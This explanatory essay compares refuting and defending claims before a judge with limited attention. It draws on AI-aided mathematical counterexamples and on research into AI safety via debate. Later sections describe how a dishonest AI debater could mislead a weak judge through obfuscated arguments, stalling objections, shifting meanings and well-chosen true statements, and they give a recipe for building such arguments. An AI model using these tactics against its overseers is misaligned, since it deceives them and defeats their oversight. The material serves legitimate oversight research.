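# Refuting and Defending a Plan When the Judge's Attention Is Limited

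## What it costs to make a claim, refute it and judge it

Many decisions are made by a third party after two sides argue. For example, an engineer proposes a design, a colleague looks for ways it could fail, and a manager who hasn't read either side's full working approves it or sends it back. The side that proposes and defends a claim or plan is the claimant, and the side that tries to show it is wrong is the refuter. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them but can examine only part of what they say.

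A refutation is a specific flaw, counterexample or reply that, if it holds, defeats the claim as stated. The claimant can often retreat to a narrower claim that the refutation does not defeat. A false refutation is an objection that fails against a sound claim but may still persuade the judge.

### Four costs

People who say refuting a claim is easy and people who say it is hard are often both right, because they are thinking of different kinds of effort.

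Claiming that 8,051 is a prime number takes one line. A refuter who tries to divide 8,051 by each prime in turn fails twenty-two times before reaching 83, which goes in exactly 97 times. The search cost is the work of finding this factor. The checking cost is the judge's work, here a single multiplication of 83 by 97. The reply cost is the claimant's work in answering an objection or repairing the plan. The claim about 8,051 cannot be repaired, but an engineer who learns that one joint in a bridge is too weak may fix it in an afternoon, or may have to redesign the span.

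The work of making a claim, refuting it and judging it falls on different people, so adding it up is not much use. A judge with ten minutes can use a refutation that took an hour or a year to find, provided that it takes less than ten minutes to confirm. A small amount of work for one person can also create a lot for another. "Have you considered how this affects every other system in the building?" takes a few seconds to ask and perhaps weeks to answer, whether or not there is anything wrong with the plan.

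Sometimes the refuter finds no flaw, the claimant has not proved that there is none, and the judge still has to decide. The burden of proof then determines which side loses. In a criminal trial it is the prosecution, and in a meeting where plans go ahead unless somebody shows a problem, it is the refuter. Mathematicians can leave a question open for a century if need be, but most judges, such as a manager with a launch date, have to decide sooner.

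### What refutes which kind of claim

How far a refuter has to search depends partly on the form of the claim. Refuting "every case works" takes one counterexample, while refuting "some case works" requires ruling out every case. No number of observations can verify a universal statement, but a single contrary one can falsify it, and Karl Popper put this asymmetry between verifying and falsifying at the centre of the philosophy of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the stock examples: nobody can conclusively verify that all swans are white, and nobody can definitively show that unicorns do not exist, because there might be one somewhere else. The difference shrinks when there are few cases. Anyone can refute "one of these twelve keys opens the door" by trying all twelve.

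Claims about plans against an opponent combine the two forms. "This plan succeeds whatever the opponent does" covers every reply the opponent might make, so one good reply refutes it. "Some plan succeeds whatever the opponent does" is much harder to refute, because the refuter needs a good reply to every possible plan. A claimant whose plan has just failed can therefore easily switch to claiming that a better one exists.

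A refuter who says that a reply defeats the plan is also making a claim, because the reply must work whatever the claimant does next. The claimant may have an answer, and the refuter may have an answer to that. In an exchange of many moves, a judge who has seen only the reply may therefore not yet have seen a refutation.

### The Jacobian conjecture: a long search and a short check

The effort needed to make a claim, refute it and judge it differed about as much as it can in July 2026, when a counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move the points of a space to new coordinates given by polynomials in the old ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches or squashes space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never crushes or folds space around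 any point. The conjecture was that for every such map, another polynomial map sends all the points back to where they started. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, describes this as the assertion that a locally invertible map is globally invertible.

The claim covers every map with a constant, non-zero determinant, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The counterexample must have such a determinant and send two different points to the same place, because no inverse can send one point back to both.

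The Jacobian conjecture was much easier to state than to defend. Ludwig Kraus wrote down the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller the general one in 1939. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that the eminent mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who claimed proofs, and that every proof contained a subtle error.

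On July 19, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The post was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. The map sends a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
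- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can do half of the judge's work by hand, which is to check that three points map to the same point. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes, and the map gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0). The other half of the work is to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which is tedious by hand but immediate with a computer algebra program.

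Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that by the time he woke up the next morning somebody had already checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, give an independent check, dated July 20, in a different proof-checking system. None of these judges had to know how Alpöge and the model found the map, or why it works.

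Finding the map was much harder. According to Monash Lens, it is easy to write down a map that merges points or one with a constant determinant, but difficult to get both properties at once. Tao gives a rough measure of the difficulty. The determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables would generally be expected to be a polynomial of degree up to 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. The map is made up of three polynomials with up to 120 coefficients each, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find such a map.

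That estimate applies to finding the first counterexample by blind search. Once it was public, finding another took much less work. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, records that an infinite family followed within a day and a geometric explanation three days after that. The paper extends this explanation into a method for constructing counterexamples in every dimension above two.

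Gao's recipe also bears on the effort needed to reply. A defender can't save the conjecture by ruling out one freakish map, because there are far too many of them. The defender can still restrict the conjecture to two dimensions, where the question remains open. Doing so takes one sentence and gives up every dimension from three upwards.

### The unit distance conjecture: when the check is costly too

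Two months earlier an AI system had refuted another well-known conjecture, and the judges had far more work to do. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and a rescaled grid does slightly better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, he thought every arrangement would have fewer than n^1.01 such pairs once n was large enough. On May 20, 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

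No single arrangement of points could have refuted the unit distance conjecture, however many unit distances it contained, because the conjecture is about what happens as the number of points, n, grows without limit. A refutation needs infinitely many arrangements that all beat the same fixed exponent. Nobody can inspect them all, so the refutation is itself a general claim that needs a proof. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a version in which the explicit exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. (A refinement by Will Sawin, one of the nine authors, raises the excess to 0.014.) With a margin of 6 × 10⁻³⁸, n would need more than 10³⁶ digits before the guaranteed number of unit-distance pairs reached even twice n, so nobody could check the result by drawing the points and counting.

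The judges had to follow the proof instead, which rests on algebraic number theory, a field far from the geometry of points in the plane. Alon and colleagues, nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI, checked it and published a shorter version with their separate reflections. The reflections show how much the effort of checking varied between judges. Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory, was convinced quickly. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he lacked the background for a detailed assessment. Victor Wang thought the checking had gone smoothly because the digested argument fits into a few pages. He thought the participants might have been less willing to put in the time for a somewhat longer argument, which is uncomfortable because a proof's length has no bearing on whether it is right.

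In the reflections, Melanie Matchett Wood says she believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent similar time looking for one a month earlier, but they had no particular reason to look. Erdős had always believed the conjecture, and Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, never considered trying to disprove it. Thomas Bloom's list of what a human would have needed to find the counterexample starts with spending serious time on the problem and seriously trying to refute it, and only later turns to technical knowledge. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in deciding that the search was worth starting. Jacob Tsimerman did search, without success, so Wood's estimate may be too optimistic.

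Even so, refuting the conjecture probably took less work than proving it would have. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof would have been mathematically far richer, and such proofs usually require wholly new insights, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The counterexample used existing tools in a new way.

Wood also warned that in many cases AI will find it easier to convince people that it has a proof or refutation than to produce a correct one. People can also reject a refutation that is correct. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the main result of a 1989 paper by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky could not be true, without showing where in the paper the mistake lay. Simpson was right, but Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar criticism and persuaded each other that it did not apply,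 and Voevodsky went on believing the result until 2013. A judge may need only minutes to confirm a faulty line once somebody points to it, but an argument that the conclusion must be false leaves the judge with two long arguments that contradict each other.

### Three kinds of limited attention

A judge's attention can be limited in three ways, and the remedies differ. A judge may be able to inspect only a few items, such as two steps out of two hundred, and then much depends on who chooses the two. A judge may have too little time, as Wang feared readers of a longer proof would, and more time would solve this. Or a judge may be unable to follow the argument at all, as Gowers was with the number theory. More time helps such a judge slowly if at all, and choosing the steps better doesn't help if the judge can't understand them. Unlike most objections to most plans, the Jacobian counterexample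 avoids all three problems, because it is a single item that can be checked in minutes with only arithmetic and a computer.

There are three positions on who has the advantage when the judge's attention is limited. The first is that refuters do, because a claimant must be right everywhere while a refuter has to show the judge only one flaw. This is the hope behind AI debate, a proposal to have two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. The second is that claimants do, because a false claim takes little effort to make and its flaw can take a great deal of work to find, especially when the claimant offers a long argument whose faulty step neither side can locate. The third is that neither role has a built-in advantage, and that who benefits depends on the rules about who bears the burden of proof, what counts as a refutation, and how many replies each side may make.

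## The case that refuters have the advantage

The best-developed argument that refuters have the advantage comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. One wins when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Each debater is the claimant for its own answer and the refuter of the other's.

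The proposal rests on a conjecture, that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting. The reasoning behind it has four premises:

- A false claim has a flaw somewhere.
- A refuter as able as the claimant can find the flaw.
- The two sides can narrow their dispute until only the flaw is at issue.
- The judge can decide that last small point, even if the whole claim was far too much to judge.

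If all four hold, a claimant who expects a competent refuter does best by telling the truth from the start.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the one reply it expects to be decisive, so nobody mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through has admitted that Alaska was wrong, and loses. This rule prevents the claimant's usual retreat to another claim.

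### Why alternating moves help a limited judge

Irving and colleagues support the conjecture with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. This judge can answer some questions alone, and more if a claimant supplies a certificate, which is evidence that the judge can check quickly, such as the two prime factors of 8,051. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such certificates.

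Claims about plans against an opponent often have no obvious certificate, because they cover every reply the opponent might make. With ten options at each turn, a game of twenty moves can go in 10²⁰ ways. Writing out one of them would prove little, because the claimant would also be choosing the opponent's moves and could pick bad ones.

With a real opponent, the judge doesn't have to check every reply to a plan. Suppose the claimant proposes a plan, the refuter picks a reply, and the judge checks only that pair. If any reply defeats the plan, a perfect refuter will pick one that does, so a plan that survives the chosen reply would have survived all the others. The same reasoning applies at every later turn, so one game of twenty moves between perfect players shows who wins the whole tree of 10²⁰ possible games.

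A polynomial-time judge with two perfect debaters can decide every problem in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is far larger. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful debaters and a polynomial-time judge to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981, before AI debate existed.

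Counting prime numbers, another example from the 2018 paper, shows the narrowing step by step. Suppose a claimant says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25, because the claimant has wrongly included 91. The judge asks for the count in each half. The claimant correctly gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, and must then give 11 for the rest to reach 26. The refuter points to the upper half, and the claimant has to split that too. Further splits narrow the error to the numbers from 76 to 100, then 89 to 100, 89 to 94, 89 to 91, and finally 91 itself. The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13, and the claimant loses. Getting from a hundred numbers to one took six halvings, and getting there from a trillion would take only forty. The judge only has to add up pairs of counts and test one number.

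### The pixel experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold such debates, so Irving and colleagues tried a much simpler version with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from six non-black pixels chosen at random, and it identified 59.4% of them correctly. Two programs with access to the whole image then debated which digit it showed. One declared the true digit in advance and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. Neither could misreport a pixel, and the judge chose between the two declared digits.

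The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine possible false digits for an image to count as a win. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account of the same work, offers the explanation that an image is more likely to contain convincing pixels for the right digit than for a wrong one. In one game, the dishonest program traced the lower curve of a 5 to make it look like a 6. The honest program countered with pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes have none.

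Much of the gain depended on the declaration. When the dishonest program could keep its options open and won if the judge made any mistake, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The rules on evidence probably mattered too. In most of the successful lies, the dishonest program claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The best way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have a white stroke, but the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels.

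People at OpenAI also played an informal version with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could say anything about the picture, but each could reveal only one pixel. The honest player tended to win. The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, because a consistent, detailed lie is hard to invent.

The MNIST experiment is good evidence that opposed debaters can help a judge who sees very little, but much weaker evidence that refuters can find flaws. Searching took the programs almost no effort, because an MNIST image has only 784 pixels and they simulated 10,000 continuations before each move with full access to the judge's network.

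### How little the judge has to read

The judge in the 2018 theorem may read the entire debate, which could be very long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of it the judge needs to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the fewest bits of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict if the debater arguing for the truth plays perfectly.

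A computation can be built from gates, each of which takes in two bits and puts out one. An AND gate, for example, puts out 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The claimant writes down the output of every gate. The refuter points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. If the final answer is false, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct gates would have given the right answer. If the final answer is true and the claimant has written down every output correctly, any gate the refuter points to will pass the judge's check, so the refutation fails.

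The judge has to inspect at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates in the computation. For a computation with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate the refuter picked, one bit for the output that the claimant wrote down for that gate, and two bits for its inputs, for a total of 23. Doubling the size of the computation adds one bit.

The main theorem covers every question that debate can decide efficiently, a class known as PSPACE/poly (PSPACE with a limited amount of fixed advice for each length of question). For these questions, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length, and no question outside the class can be decided with so few bits. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same method to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, the claimant writes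 out every step of the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and the refuter may point to one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs to read around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however complex the question is. But 20 bits is the minimum for any question of that length whose answer depends on every bit. If the computation behind the verdict had 2⁶⁰ gates, the formula would give 63 bits. That is about as much information as eight typed characters, so the judge would still have very little to read.

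### What the theorems leave out

None of these results includes the work the debaters must do. In the million-gate example, the refuter must recompute a million gates, which a computer can do in an instant. A debate about the number of primes up to a 300-digit number would take about a thousand rounds, and a judge with a computer could easily follow it. But the debaters would need to know the exact counts, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10¹⁵⁰ steps. The theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

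Irving and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and offer the complexity results only as analogies. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe the assumption as being that the honest side can simulate an exponential number of steps. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. They also doubt that any AI, however advanced, will solve the hardest cases of the hardest problems in PSPACE.

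Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) prove in *Refereed Learning* that a judge can get by with very little checking while the debaters do an enormous amount of searching. Their judge must choose the more accurate of two predictive models, and testing a single prediction takes an expensive experiment. Two rival debaters, one of them honest, report what the experiments would show. If their reports differ, the judge runs one disputed experiment and, for all the others, relies on the debater who got it right. One experiment is enough, whereas with a single adviser the judge would have to run almost all of them to choose as precisely. But the debaters' work can grow exponentially with the size of the inputs, and the paper shows that no general method with this precision avoids that.

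Making the debaters equally able does not solve the problem either. Irving and colleagues suggest matching them by training one model to argue against itself, because a much stronger claimant might tell lies that the refuter cannot expose. But equal debaters may both be unable to find a flaw. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument so obfuscated that the opponent can only guess where the false step is.

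Some false claims have no flawed step. For example, a claimant asked to simulate a thousand coin flips could report heads every time. No single flip is suspicious, although the whole sequence is absurd. A refuter could point to the total in this case, but Irving and colleagues do not believe there is always such a giveaway, and they left the problem open.

The theorems also assume a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they already wanted to, and that debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later found such a threshold with language models as judges. Mistakes matter more when the verdicts also train the debaters. Lechner and colleagues prove that a few wrong verdicts can then lead to several times as many wrong answers. Holland,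 Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can win by choosing true statements that also lead the judge to believe something else.

### When a short debate favours the truth

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) keeps the all-powerful debaters but limits the judge's attention. In its model, called feature debate, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters know the value of every feature but can only reveal true values, one at a time. After each side has revealed N of them, the judge works out the most reasonable answer from that evidence, ignoring that the debaters chose what to reveal.

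If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the judge reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the judge can be completely wrong.

Suppose a claimant says that all twenty valves in a plant work. The judge starts out thinking that each valve is as likely to work as not, and each side may show ten things. If a valve is broken, the refuter shows it, and the debate is effectively over in one move. If they all work, the claimant shows ten working valves while the refuter shows irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the claim a probability of (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, even though it is true. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair. The refuter has the advantage whether or not the claim is true, so the advantage is useless to the judge.

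Other questions stay open until the judge has checked everything. Whether the number of broken valves is odd or even depends on all twenty, so a judge who has seen nineteen still knows nothing about the answer. If many valves are broken, a judge who expected nearly all of them to work does even worse, feeling sure of the answer but reversing it after each broken valve.

A dishonest refuter can also stall. Suppose a plan has an unusual problem and, by luck, an equally unusual feature that fixes it. When the refuter reveals the problem, the judge's confidence in the plan falls to zero, and the claimant must use a turn to reveal the fix. With enough objections like this, or with one that takes many turns to answer, the refuter can exhaust the judge's patience before the claimant has made the case for the plan. These false refutations work because answering them takes at least as many turns as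 raising them.

Speaking last helps too, since nobody can answer the final point. In the pixel experiment with four pixels and no declared digits, the honest program won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. Debates between language models also favour the second speaker, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order as a test, because a large change in the outcome is a warning sign that the debate is probably far from the truth. The test misses some failures, such as the debate about twenty working valves, which goes equally wrong in either order.

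Short debates do much better on two kinds of question. In the first, the pieces of evidence are independent, like survey answers from people who have never met. Their weights add up, so both sides lead with their strongest evidence and it doesn't matter who speaks first. The judge can stop once the losing side's remaining arguments are too weak to change the result, although that side may still have a great many weak arguments that the limit kept out. In the second, each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. Even if each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature, the error after a hundred rounds is less than a thousandth of the answer's possible range. Many plans are more like the valves than the survey, because one failed part can ruin the whole plan.

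Kovařík and Carey point out that debaters in their model, unlike people in ordinary arguments, cannot make a broader claim, such as "one of the valves is broken", and then have to stand by it. If they could, the judge could ask the refuter which valve is broken. If the refuter named the seventh, inspecting that valve would settle the debate, and naming none would mean that the refuter had not given a refutation. The judge would therefore have to inspect at most one valve, whichever side is right. But this is fair only if a refuter who rightly says that a valve is broken can also find out which one.

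## The case that claimants have the advantage

A refuter can be certain that a claim is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that people arguing for false answers could often put their opponents in this position deliberately. They call a long argument for a false conclusion an obfuscated argument when neither side can locate its flaw. If claimants can produce such arguments easily, an equally able refuter may still lose.

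### The physics debates at OpenAI

The finding came from an attempt to test AI debate with people in place of the AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood physics debated before a judge who knew much less about it. One argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other argued for a worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

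The first debates, in which each side could write whatever it liked, did not work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from weak points. They also exploited ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg melting in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice and the air or the ice alone, depending on which meaning suited the step under attack.

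The team changed the rules to deal with both problems. Each side now made a few short claims, the other side objected, and the next round was only about one of those objections. A debater could also cross-examine a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of an earlier statement, which couldn't know what answer would be convenient later. (People can't be copied, so the human debaters went back and replayed the debate if an answer surprised them.)

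Another problem remained after these changes. In a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. Barnes was fairly sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, which seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe and so a longer jet. The honest side could not identify the wrong step. The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded the judge, but the judge would then have been weighing two whole arguments against each other, as with Simpson's objection to Kapranov and Voevodsky, instead of settling one small point.

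By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. Geoffrey Irving and others had already pointed out that the best play in a debate might be too hard for real debaters to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest person could often cause this on purpose, in ordinary language.

The evidence is informal. In an interview for an AI safety podcast, Barnes told Filan (2021) that the team had not robustly shown the problem by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments and looked them over. Barnes was pessimistic but did not think others were obliged to agree yet. A reader of *Debate update* asked whether the team had given the arguments to other experts to find the flaw, and the answer was "not systematically".

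### One flaw in a thousand steps

Barnes and Christiano give three conditions for an obfuscated argument, in a debate where both sides know that the conclusion is false:

- A small number of flawed steps are enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search would probably miss them.
- Neither debater knows where they are.

The third condition covers the claimant as well as the refuter. In AI debate the two are usually copies of one model, so the refuter would know about any flaw the claimant had planted. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power through a few key phrases he wrote into bills. Legislators passed the bills without noticing the phrases. An opponent who knew the law as well as Moses did could have pointed them out, so debate should work well against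 drafters like him. It works much less well against a claimant who doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check 20. If the judge picks them at random, the chance of finding the wrong step is 2%. Even 500 checks would find it only half the time. If 50 of the steps were wrong, 20 checks would find at least one almost two-thirds of the time, which is why the first condition matters.

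The narrowing that worked for counting primes doesn't help here. Ten halvings can narrow 1,000 steps to one, but the refuter has to know each time which half contains the error. A refuter who guesses will reach the right step in about one in a thousand debates.

Barnes and colleagues describe a version of the counting problem in which this happens. The debaters can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones. Suppose the claimant's total for a large range is too high by eight. The claimant adjusts the estimates for the two halves to add up to the false total, so each is about four too high. Both still look reasonable, so the refuter can't object to either in particular. After three splits the excess is about one per piece, and after that most pieces are correct. By the time the debate reaches a range small enough to count, the claimant's number for it is probably right.

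A few spot checks can even make the judge more confident in a false claim. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a small experiment with language models, the debaters argued about invented countries. The dishonest side won 1.9% of the debates when the judge could not check facts and 9.4% when it could check two. With a weaker judge, two checks raised the dishonest side's win rate from 18.6% to 26.1%. Most of the weaker judge's new mistakes came from checking a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and then trusting that side more. The stronger judge's new mistakes came mainly from an unreliable fact-checker. Nearly every step of an obfuscated argument is true, so a step chosen for a spot check will nearly always pass.

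### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a claimant can build such an argument for any false claim, F. The claimant first picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and that neither side can settle, for example that some digit of pi too far out to compute is even. The argument then has two steps:

- Step 1: A is true.
- Step 2: If A is true, then F is true.

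Together the steps prove F, which is false, so one of them must be wrong. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So step 2 is wrong if A is true, and step 1 is wrong if A is false. The refuter knows that F is false but doesn't know which step to attack.

Suppose the refuter attacks step 1. The claimant picks a second unknown statement, B, and defends step 1 with two more steps:

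- Step 1.1: If B is true, then A is true.
- Step 1.2: If step 1.1 is true, then A is true.

The claimant can defend step 2 in the same way, with a third unknown statement, C:

- Step 2.1: If C is true, then step 2 is true.
- Step 2.2: If step 2.1 is true, then step 2 is true.

Exactly one of these four smaller steps is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one:

| A | The other unknown | The false step |
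|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |

Each further round doubles the number of steps and leaves exactly one of them false, so after ten rounds one step in 1,024 is false. The claimant doesn't have to write out all the steps, because a debate follows only one branch, and ten unknown statements are enough to reach the end of that branch.

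For ordinary questions, Barnes and Christiano suggest that the claimant pick sub-claims an honest debater might make, since no sensible judge would accept an argument about ice that depended on the digits of pi. Each sub-claim should probably be true if the claimant's answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. A claimant who does this many times will usually end up with several false assumptions that nobody has caught, and can easily use them to defend a false answer.

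### Why the judge can't simply punish long arguments

A judge who rejects any long argument when the refuter insists that it has a flaw somewhere may also reject correct arguments, because a dishonest refuter can say the same about them.

Correct arguments are often long because experts take shortcuts that a layperson has no reason to trust. An expert may be rightly 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out an argument that a layperson can check step by step in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano started writing out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, and each argument had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The widest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is probably too much to expect.

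The example with 1,000 steps shows how little the judge can learn. If the argument is sound, all 20 checks will succeed. If it has one flaw, there is still a 98% chance that all 20 will succeed. A judge who started out undecided should therefore be about 50.5% confident in the argument after 20 successful checks. Accepting the argument on that basis would let false claims win, while rejecting it would let a refuter defeat any true claim that needs a long argument, without doing any work.

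Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless many steps are wrong. Debate between polynomial-time debaters can then solve only problems in the complexity class MA, instead of those in PSPACE. MA is roughly NP with a judge who may also toss coins, so the second debater adds much less to what a claimant could achieve alone with a certificate.

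### Testing primes and finding factors

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding those primes, and finding them was far beyond any method known in 2020.

The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors because a standard test shows it isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but a refuter who could reliably tell which one could find a factor by repeating the question for different values of X. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a version in which the claimant divides the possible factors into many ranges and says that each range contains no factor. At most two of these statements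 are false, and the refuter can find them only by checking every range.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side's proof, that one of its steps must be wrong but it is impossible to say which. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably tell the two complaints apart here. Mathematicians understand primality tests well enough to decide quickly whether a proposed step is right. An able refuter would find any mistake in the proof, so a refuter who can't name one is probably bluffing. But a refuter who can't name a factor of RSA-2048 may be honest, because nobody else could name one either.

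So a long argument need not protect a false claim if the debaters understand the subject well enough to know which part must be wrong, and the honest debater can convince the judge that they do. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to somebody who knew that energy arguments are usually simpler, but that in a debate about quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. An expert who has picked up this sense from solving hundreds of problems may be unable to prove it to a layperson.

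### How common the hard cases are

In later comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe for building obfuscated arguments would not work for every claim. The debaters' knowledge might be organised so that they can usually tell where the flaw is, and most of what they know might have a short, stable honest argument. Barnes added that the honest side in the physics debates may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

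An example from Li and colleagues shows how much independent evidence can help a claimant. The claimant says that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a conclusion. If the claimant counts 50 papers in favour, one bad paper overturns the majority, and the refuter may have to check all 50 to find it. If the claimant counts 66, the majority is false only if at least 17 of those are bad. Ten random checks would then find a bad paper about 96% of the time, whereas ten checks would find a single bad paper among 50 only 20% of the time. An honest claimant with 66 good papers can therefore offer an argument that is long but easy to test.

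Some true claims lack evidence like this. Barnes mentions an AI system that has learned to translate without seeing any translated text. It may translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for the translation that a person could follow. Barnes thought such cases might be fairly rare. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* doubted that lying would be easy even in these cases, since a false translation would probably soon contradict itself.

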